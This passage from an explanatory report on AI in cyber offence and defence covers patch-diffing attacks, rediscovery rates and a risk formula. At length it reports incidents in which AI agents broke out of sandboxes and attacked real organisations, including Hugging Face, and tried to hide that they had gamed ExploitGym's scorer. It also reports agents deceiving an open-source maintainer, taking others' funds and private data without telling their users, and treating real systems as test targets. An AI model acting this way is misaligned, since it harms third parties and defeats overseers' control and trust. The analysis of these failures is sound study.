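Less skilled attackers can download a ready-made attack tool. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program that connects to an AI model and turns a plain-language goal into an attack. ARTEX's developer published it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from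 financial institutions.

The 13 November version of the FBI's alert says that an attack on a backup service enabled access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The text reprinted six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts, which is a much weaker claim.

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in late November. Four succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targets ran critical infrastructure, and attackers got into two of those without causing major disruption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

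Attackers are succeeding with AI agents. But the British centre says that the weaknesses they exploit are old ones, such as passwords left in shared code and services that don't require a login. The FBI found that most of the ARTEX installations it examined ran on Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. Models well below the frontier can exploit such weaknesses, and an organisation doesn't need Astra to fix them.

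Unknown flaws have played a smaller part so far. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May, describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Google thinks it may have prevented the large attack the exploit was meant for.

### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

If nobody else would have noticed the missing check in the clinics' booking system, repairing it prevents no attacks. The value of a defender's search therefore depends on rediscovery, which is when a second party, such as an attacker, independently finds the same vulnerability. Researchers were arguing about how often this happens long before anyone used AI systems to look for vulnerabilities.

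Eric Rescorla took the gloomiest view in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). He studied the dates on which people had found flaws in several operating systems and saw no clear evidence that flaws were becoming scarcer. If years of searching don't make flaws scarcer, there must be a great many of them, and two people are unlikely to find the same one. Rescorla inferred, without measuring it directly, that the rate of rediscovery could be close to zero, in which case most of the work of finding and patching flaws would bring little benefit.

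Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and concluded that a second party found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

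The samples probably explain much of the difference. People who build secret exploits prefer flaws that others are likely to miss, while reports on popular browsers come from many researchers looking at the same code. The time limit matters too. If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would find about 44% in ten years, and plenty of software stays in use that long.

All of these rates predate AI search and describe human researchers with different habits and tools, few of whom could have read an entire operating system. Now many people run the same handful of models over the same code, which should make rediscovery more common. In OpenAI's search of Linux, other people had already fixed or publicly discussed 360 of the 948 flaws, or 38%, which provides some support for this. The 38% isn't an annual rate, and many of those people were presumably defenders, so the chance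 that an attacker would find a given flaw could be much lower.

Weaker models can also find new flaws. In April, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Forescout, a company that sells security products, had tested 50 models. Using widely available tools, Forescout found four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a program that manages network access. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already examined by hand.

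Still, a defender with a much better model will find some flaws that an attacker's model would miss, which is a problem for the race argument. A large lead gives defenders more time to make repairs, but attackers would have found fewer of the flaws by themselves, so they learn more from each published patch. With a small lead, defenders and attackers find more of the same flaws, but defenders have less time to repair them.

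### Whether a program's flaws run out

Defenders can hope to find and fix every flaw only if the supply is limited. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* recalls that the security expert Dan Geer asked whether vulnerabilities in software can be counted as one might count frogs in a pond. If a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers find 100 of them at random, any given flaw has a 10% chance of being among them. With 100,000 flaws, the chance is 0.1%, and repairing a few hundred makes almost no difference.

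MTS thinks the early results from Mythos support the view that the supply of flaws is limited. The model found only one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and several hundred flaws in Firefox. This is what one would expect if each further flaw takes more effort to find. MTS wanted to see how the next generation of models would do on code that earlier models had already helped to fix.

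GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox even after several rounds of repair. Programmers also keep adding code, and new mistakes with it. Flaws may become scarce much sooner in an old program that rarely changes than in a browser.

Attackers have needed few unknown flaws. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. In 2026 the average rose to 11 a month, with 22 in August, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. These counts include only the cases that somebody noticed, but they are far smaller than the tens of thousands of flaws that Glasswing's partners reported finding. Attackers might never have used most of those flaws.

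### How a patch reveals the flaw

Finding a zero-day means searching a whole program, but a patch narrows the search to the lines that changed. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the clinics' booking system will see an added check that each letter belongs to the patient requesting it, and can guess that clinics without the update will let one patient read another's letters. This comparison used to take time and skill, but attackers can now give much of the work to AI. Google's researchers think attackers may gain more from using AI this way than from using it to hunt for zero-days, because there is much less code to read.

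An attacker using AI agents can turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours of starting work. On 27 August 2026 PaperCut, whose software manages printing in schools and offices, published a warning about two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a customer's server. According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, one attacker began using AI agents on 31 August to compare the patched and unpatched software, look for exploits that others had published, and build and test working attacks. The first break-in came just under four hours after the attacker started work.

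The main campaign began the next morning, and at their fastest the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. On more than half of the compromised systems, an attacker could now get passwords without exploiting another flaw. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, so the attacker hadn't needed a frontier American one.

The attacker couldn't fully control these agents either. They broke into systems in several of the 28 countries the attacker had listed as off limits, including nine systems in South Africa, and GreyNoise doesn't know why.

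Organisations had more than four hours to install the patch. The attacker started four days after PaperCut's warning, and anyone who had updated by then was safe from this campaign. When GreyNoise last observed the campaign, the attacker had taken full control of the wider network at only 12 victims. A web firewall stopped at least one attempt.

Defenders looking for flaws did not cause the harm in the PaperCut case either. Riley reports that attackers were already exploiting the two flaws as zero-days in late August. PaperCut had to release a patch, even though the patch helped another attacker reach hundreds of organisations that had not installed it. This matters for delegation because a defender who finds a flaw first and publishes a repair also starts a race between attackers and the organisations that need to install it.

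In open-source software, the race between attackers and defenders can start before users have a repair to install. AI helped someone find two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A video of an attack and an early copy of the repaired code were public before the official repair came out on 21 October, so for a short time attackers could study the repair while every affected website was still vulnerable.

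So a head start in searching for flaws doesn't guarantee that defenders will repair them before attackers can use them. The 4 to 7 months that AISI measured would be plenty for a company that fixes its own code in days. For open-source projects it has been too short, judging by how few of Glasswing's findings maintainers had repaired after about seven months.

### A simple test

A little arithmetic shows when finding and patching a flaw reduces the danger. It needs three quantities:

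- r is the chance that attackers would find the flaw anyway.
- q is the chance that they build an attack from the patch.
- u is the share of systems still unpatched by then.

If defenders leave the flaw alone and attackers find it, every system is open to attack. The expected share of systems exposed is therefore r. If defenders publish a patch, attackers may learn about the flaw from it, but they can reach only the systems that haven't installed it. The expected share exposed is u × q. Finding and patching the flaw helps if

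r > u × q

Suppose that 300 clinics use the booking system. The numbers below are illustrations and not estimates for any real program.

| r | q | u | u × q | Clinics exposed if nobody looks | Clinics exposed after a patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 18 | 45 | Harm |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 150 | 45 | Benefit |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 81% | 150 | 243 | Harm |

With r at 6%, close to RAND's figure for one year, the search does harm because the patch reveals a flaw that attackers would probably have missed. Raising r to 50% reverses the result because attackers would often have found the flaw while all 300 clinics were vulnerable. The race argument assumes this situation. In the last case rediscovery is just as likely, but the search still does harm because attackers nearly always build an attack from the patch before most clinics have installed it.

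As AI improves, q may approach 100%, but exploits written with AI don't always work. After the fix for the PHP flaws came out, hundreds of supposed exploits, probably written with AI's help, appeared online but did not work. If q reaches 100%, the test becomes r > u, meaning that the chance that attackers would have found the flaw must be greater than the share of systems still unpatched when they strike. With r at 50%, more than half of the clinics would need to install the update in time, and with r at 6%, more than 94% would.

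Owners can lower u by turning on automatic updates. An owner who can't patch a server yet can get much the same protection by taking it off the public internet or putting it behind a firewall. But some machines will never receive a patch. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer got updates. There is no public evidence that AI agents carried out those attacks. If someone published a new flaw in such controllers, their owners could do little except disconnect them.

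The test is easiest to pass when the software runs only on its owner's computers. A bank that repairs a flaw in its own website doesn't have to send the new code to anyone, so outsiders have no patch to compare and q is close to zero. Even a small chance of rediscovery then justifies the search. The race argument is strongest for this kind of software and much weaker for software that thousands of organisations install and update themselves.

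### What the test leaves out

The test treats every exposed system as equally harmed. But an attacker with a zero-day may use it quietly against a few valuable targets for years, while an attack built from a patch tends to be widespread, easy to notice and short. A year of secret access to one hospital could do more damage than brief break-ins at fifty print servers, so finding the flaw could be worthwhile even when the test suggests otherwise.

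The calculation also leaves out time. The share of unpatched systems falls day by day, and r depends on how long the software will stay in use. A flaw with a 6% chance of rediscovery this year may be almost certain to be found next year if a better open-weight model is released. Waiting would then only delay the patch and the attacks that follow it. But if users will replace a program in six months, it may be better to leave it alone.

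The three quantities also affect each other. Better models raise both r and q, so the fact that attackers are becoming more capable doesn't settle the question. A patch may reveal a type of mistake that exists in other programs, which increases the harm, or remove several flaws at once, which increases the benefit. The calculation leaves out flaws that are found but not repaired, although thieves could steal the records of them.

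Finally, the test leaves out any harm the agent does while searching. It only compares a world in which defenders have found and patched a flaw with one in which they haven't. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working on an evaluation, and their break-in would not have counted as defence whatever the value of r.

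## Agents that go on past their limits

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not a target in any of the exercises. They had reason to know that this was out of scope, and many noted it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Those agents carried on because they were stuck.

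### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

In each exercise, the agent must exploit a named vulnerability in a program. To prove it has succeeded, it submits a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to read only after breaking into the program. Under the instructions, the agent had to use the named vulnerability and would fail if it got the flag another way. This is grade 2 work.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents worked without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. They also lacked the standing instructions that tell the customer versions to stay within bounds, and no automatic reviewer checked their riskier actions. OpenAI had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on this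 evaluation. The remaining safeguard was the sandbox, which was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, though OpenAI could remove confidential details before they published. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard problems and to collaborate with other agents.

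### How one stuck agent led to a break-in

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its exercise was impossible because the vulnerability it had to use could never reveal the flag. It left a message asking for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched joined the message board.

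The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and took full control of at least one. They also copied four private code repositories, some internal data and many of the passwords and keys that Hugging Face's systems use. Within 13 hours of first running commands on a single server, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. During the attack, they used a stranger's account at another company and took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service.

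Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because agents were breaking into its internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, they realised that OpenAI's own agents were probably the intruders.

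Most of the attackers had stopped long before that. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Neither published investigation suggests anyone at OpenAI decided to stop the attack.

### What the agents were looking for

The agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. Most of them already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without exploiting anything. But they had also read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to make a false solution pass as a real one, including altering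 the records of their own actions.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting hold of shared systems or login details in general | 66 |
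| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The figures are therefore rough, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that most of the agents already had the right flag and kept going because of what they believed about the scorer.

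The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Many agents also recognised the limit they were crossing. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The agent that had paused treated this as authorisation and continued, although no agent had the authority to widen the scope.

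A few agents left the message board after seeing what the others were doing, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, on the grounds that this would be manipulation. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators searched the records of about 1,300 agents and found that between three and six had considered telling a human. None of them did, in some cases because they saw no way to.

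The risk from a single agent working alone is a poor guide to the risk from many. Only a small percentage of the agents found the message board, but nearly all of those that did went along with what the others were doing.

### Reward hacking

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the episode an extended version of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers never intended. In OpenAI's standard example, from about ten years ago, a program trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle past the same targets forever because this scored more than finishing the race.

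Reward hacking comes from the way developers train these models with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scorer grades only the result, a cheat that produces the right result earns the same reward as honest work.

OpenAI found that agents had gone past their limits while it was training the research model. One agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a security flaw to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the page had no setting for this, so the agent took administrator control of the machine and changed the time there. Over one training run, agents probed the systems around them more and more often.

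Impossible tasks make this worse. Suppose a model attempts a difficult task 10,000 times, solves it honestly in 2,000 attempts and cheats successfully in 10. Cheating accounts for about 0.5% of the successes, so training mostly strengthens honest work. But if the task can't be solved honestly, the 10 cheats are the only successes, and training rewards only cheating, even if it was rare at first.

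The model also has no reason to stop if giving up and failing both score zero. Another attempt can only help, and as the permitted approaches fail, those left to try are increasingly likely to be forbidden. A person in this position would tell the examiner that the question was broken. The ExploitGym agents could not do this, or at least did not expect to pass by doing it.

Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

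Extra time explains part of that gap. An agent with an easy exercise finishes early, while a stuck one has days to explore. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, and it had given some of them far more time than its customers can buy. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate here, but an owner who gives an agent a hard problem and a large budget will usually also give it a lot of time.

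OpenAI's argument that training encouraged these habits also rests only on its own evidence, since Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose. The wish for a high score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help others. One wrote, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice." OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents worked as teams.

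Training a model to give up sooner would make it less useful to defenders, because much of its value to them comes from persistence. An agent that abandons a suspected flaw after an hour will miss exploits that take a day to develop. But an honest report of "I could not exploit this" is useful to a defender in a way that it isn't to an examiner, because it helps the defender decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI has since begun to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping. It will be difficult to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, and rewarding a model for stopping also gives it an incentive to stop too early.

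### The warnings from May onwards

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't access. It kept looking for a way to get them, and tried but failed to break through the restriction. Four days later another agent needed a file of protein data and left a note for any agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

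| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who later led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents working on ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
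| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | OpenAI considered the problem fixed | Evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | No alarm went off until 19 July |

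In early July OpenAI rebuilt a service that kept breaking because agents with no permitted way to succeed were looking for other ways. The rebuild did not address that cause. It wiped the old message board, but OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using such boards, and the agents set up another in about a day.

An alert about hacking is also easy to dismiss during a hacking test. The agents were supposed to be attacking something, so whoever was on call on 27 June had to judge whether they were attacking the right target. A clinic's technician who sees a security agent scanning the network would face the same question with much less help. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. CyberScoop reports that the company regards the incident as a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model do what people intend,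 as much as a failure of security.

### The UK institute's test

Less than a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attacked simulated company networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. This meant no agent had to escape containment to reach outside systems. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations.

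In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent people messages, some with harmful files attached, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent deceiving a real person at length without being told to.

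AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and shut everything down within an hour. By then the agents had been active for three days. AISI found no evidence that they had harmed anyone, but it admits that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer was doing the kind of review that already overwhelms many open-source projects.

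The rates differed sharply between models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

This one-in-five rate is not a reliable estimate of how likely Mythos 5 is to attack strangers. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. They weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's misbehaviour may therefore account for several of the nine runs.

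The task was also unusual because it was hard and, in some runs, AISI had set it up wrongly, so that the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the scope. Nobody had told the agents that strangers on the internet were off limits. Checking a booking system for missing permissions is an easier job, and the same model would normally do it with filters on and often without internet access. The rate for that kind of work could be close to zero, but AISI's figures can't show whether it is.

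The faulty set-up doesn't fully explain why the agent targeted real people, because it also did so in some runs where it had all the information it needed to solve the task as intended. An impossible task does make this behaviour more likely.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name fits AISI's case well, since a genie grants the wish and ignores what the person obviously meant. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the instructions there specified a method, and the agents spent days trying to hide that they hadn't used it.

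### Seven more cases from OpenAI

In October OpenAI disclosed seven more incidents, after disclosing three earlier in the month. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) describes several of them, all from June. In one, a research model updating a cryptocurrency trading program needed to pay a small fee on a test network, where the currency has no value. Nobody had given it any funds, so it found and used someone else's account, reasoning that the money was effectively abandoned. The loss was trivial, but as OpenAI says, the model had substituted its own judgement about harm for the owner's permission.

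In a more serious case, OpenAI had asked a model to collect figures from a public research dashboard. The model entered the internal systems of the organisation concerned, changed a setting and downloaded private tables with 147,451 rows. It then restored the setting and did not tell its user about any of this. In a third case, a model looking for public statistics found ways round its internet restrictions and kept testing them after it had the figures it needed.

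None of these three jobs called for hacking. One was routine programming and the other two were searches for data, so an agent may break into a system that stands in its way even when nobody has told it to attack anything. OpenAI found the cryptocurrency case in its own records of its model three months after it happened.

### Whether the test conditions were to blame

Developers can reasonably reply that they had removed the safeguards on purpose and that some of the tasks were broken. The model mainly responsible at OpenAI was a prototype, which the company says in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) it never meant to release. Damage in a crash test does not show that a car is unsafe to drive, and the same may be true of misbehaviour in these tests. AISI also says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

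OpenAI has evidence for its position. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often a model attacks the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in ordinary products could cut that rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and the company estimates that its monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

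These are OpenAI's own results, and its technical report describes some of them as preliminary. "Can fall" also suggests a best case. When agents share what they learn, having fewer of them does not necessarily reduce the damage in proportion. A 100-fold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent found the Hugging Face login details that the others used, and another was the first to run commands on the company's servers, though seven agents might never have pooled enough knowledge to get in.

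The reply is convincing about ordinary chatbot use but weaker about defenders with special access, because they work in conditions similar to those in the tests. OpenAI removes some filters for them. Some build their own systems around a model, as Mozilla did, and so don't automatically get the instructions that produced the 100-fold drop. Defenders also tend to run many agents for a long time on hard problems.

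Their work also regularly includes tasks that cannot be completed, because nobody knows in advance whether a given flaw can be exploited. In OpenAI's October search of Linux, the agents built no root exploit for 776 (45%) of the confirmed flaws, and probably no such exploit exists for some of them. An agent working through such a list will repeatedly be in the same position as the stuck ExploitGym agents.

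Like the prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, took part in the attack on Hugging Face and in AISI's incident, though on a much smaller scale both times. Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypot test suggests that newer models may behave better. This is real progress, but it covers one kind of opportunity to misbehave, and it came after OpenAI knew what to train against.

One safeguard, the sandbox, was in place at OpenAI throughout. It was meant to hold even if the model misbehaved, but it failed because the agents were good at finding unknown software flaws, the skill that makes them worth using. An owner who keeps every filter on would still have to build a sandbox that can withstand the agent inside it.

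The reply may be strongest for AISI's case, because the agent may not have known that it was lying to a real person. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and its evidence so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it would have seen its lies as part of the exercise too. That kind of mistake played a central part in three break-ins that Anthropic has disclosed, and even a model that is willing to respect its limits can make it.

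## Agents that take real systems for part of a test

Suppose the clinics set an agent to practise break-ins on a fictional clinic called Elmbrook, which exists only in a sandbox. A real clinic in another town happens to have the same name, and someone has left the sandbox connected to the internet. The agent searches for Elmbrook, finds the real clinic's website and breaks in. It has done what it was asked to do, and it may not know that this clinic is real. The break-in would have been harmless in the sandbox, but a human tester who did the same to the real clinic would probably be committing a crime.

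An agent in this position can be wrong about whether the system is real and, separately, about whether it has permission to attack it. Anthropic's models made both mistakes in 2026. At grade 4 of delegation every target is real, so an agent that works out that Elmbrook is a real clinic may still not realise that it has to stop.

### What Anthropic told its models

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's machine and get a flag like those in ExploitGym. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, built the exercises. The models ran with reduced safeguards, though they had been through their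 usual safety training.

Anthropic told the agent that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines in the exercise had a working internet connection. The instructions also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. An agent that came across a stranger's server had therefore been told that no such server was reachable, and it had no list of permitted targets to check.

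### Three models, three reactions

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. This happened in four runs. The agents took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the worst run, the agent downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account, and it stopped only when it lost access. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the system was real but carried on.

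Mythos 5 decided to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. Early on, it noted that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. It spent most of the run getting past the registry's sign-up checks, and at one point it looked for money to pay for what it needed.

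The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. The harm was smaller than the number of systems suggests, but the agent had done nothing to limit it, since anyone could have installed the package and it was PyPI's security systems that removed it. When the scanners appeared, Mythos 5 took them for part of the exercise.

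The third model was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target disappeared partway through because the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and ran many tests to check whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, believing that the machines around its old target belonged to other contestants. It eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

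### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic found these break-ins in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and by 24 July had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions and that Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, says less precisely that none of the three had detected them.

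The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them involved a break-in. That is about 1 in 23,500. If p is the chance that a single run ends in a break-in and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of runs | Expected runs with a break-in | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
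| 10,000 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 | 99% |

The last row could equally describe a thousand clinics that each run an agent a hundred times, though each clinic could reasonably ignore its own risk. The number of runs is also a poor guide to the number of victims. One of Anthropic's six put malicious code on 15 systems. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part and had no reason to watch for it.

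The figure of 1 in 23,500 is uncertain. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, so it may be fairer to count three accidents, or 1 in 47,000. But the total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. If only a tenth of them had a working connection, the rate among those was ten times higher.

The review also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic found in August in a set of runs with internet access that its search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as serious. Many of those records had nothing to do with hacking, so the overall rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million, means very little.

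In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognised this and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured its test software. The model tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it searched for other machines, took administrator control of one that belonged to a stranger and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its computing budget.

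Some of this might have been easy to prevent by giving the agents a working way to quit. Anthropic later replayed the research model's run from the moment its target disappeared, this time telling the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. The model quit within four turns in every replay.

### The same fault at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Irregular tests models for several developers, and the fault affected at least three others. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into an outside service. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1. They also report, citing an unnamed source, that a break-in OpenAI had disclosed that week, separate from the Hugging Face incident, happened in the same Irregular evaluation.

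Meta's spokesman blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the model had exploited a vulnerability in the service. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* cites a report by The Information that the model also altered the company's internal environment, which would be more serious. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, according to Anews' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Irregular said the case "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". This is somewhat reassuring about the models' abilities, but less so about the victims' safety, because it means a break-in required nothing sophisticated.

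Google's case was the last to become public, although it happened in May. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that a fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real one, and that Google's Gemini model guessed a password to get into the real company's service. It entered two other companies' systems using publicly available login details. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the incident in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

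Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini believed the sites were within the scope of the evaluation. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that the model stopped by itself each time, and that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini took no information. Even so, "worked as intended" is generous, because Gemini stopped only after it had broken into three companies' systems.

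Google's account also calls for caution because it describes Gemini's three stops without reporting a test of how dependably the model stops. Anthropic, which had emphasised that its research model stopped, tested this by replaying the run from the moment the model recognised the real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It might still have stopped later in the others, but the good behaviour that Anthropic had reported in July looks more like luck than consistent behaviour.

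### Was this an operational failure?

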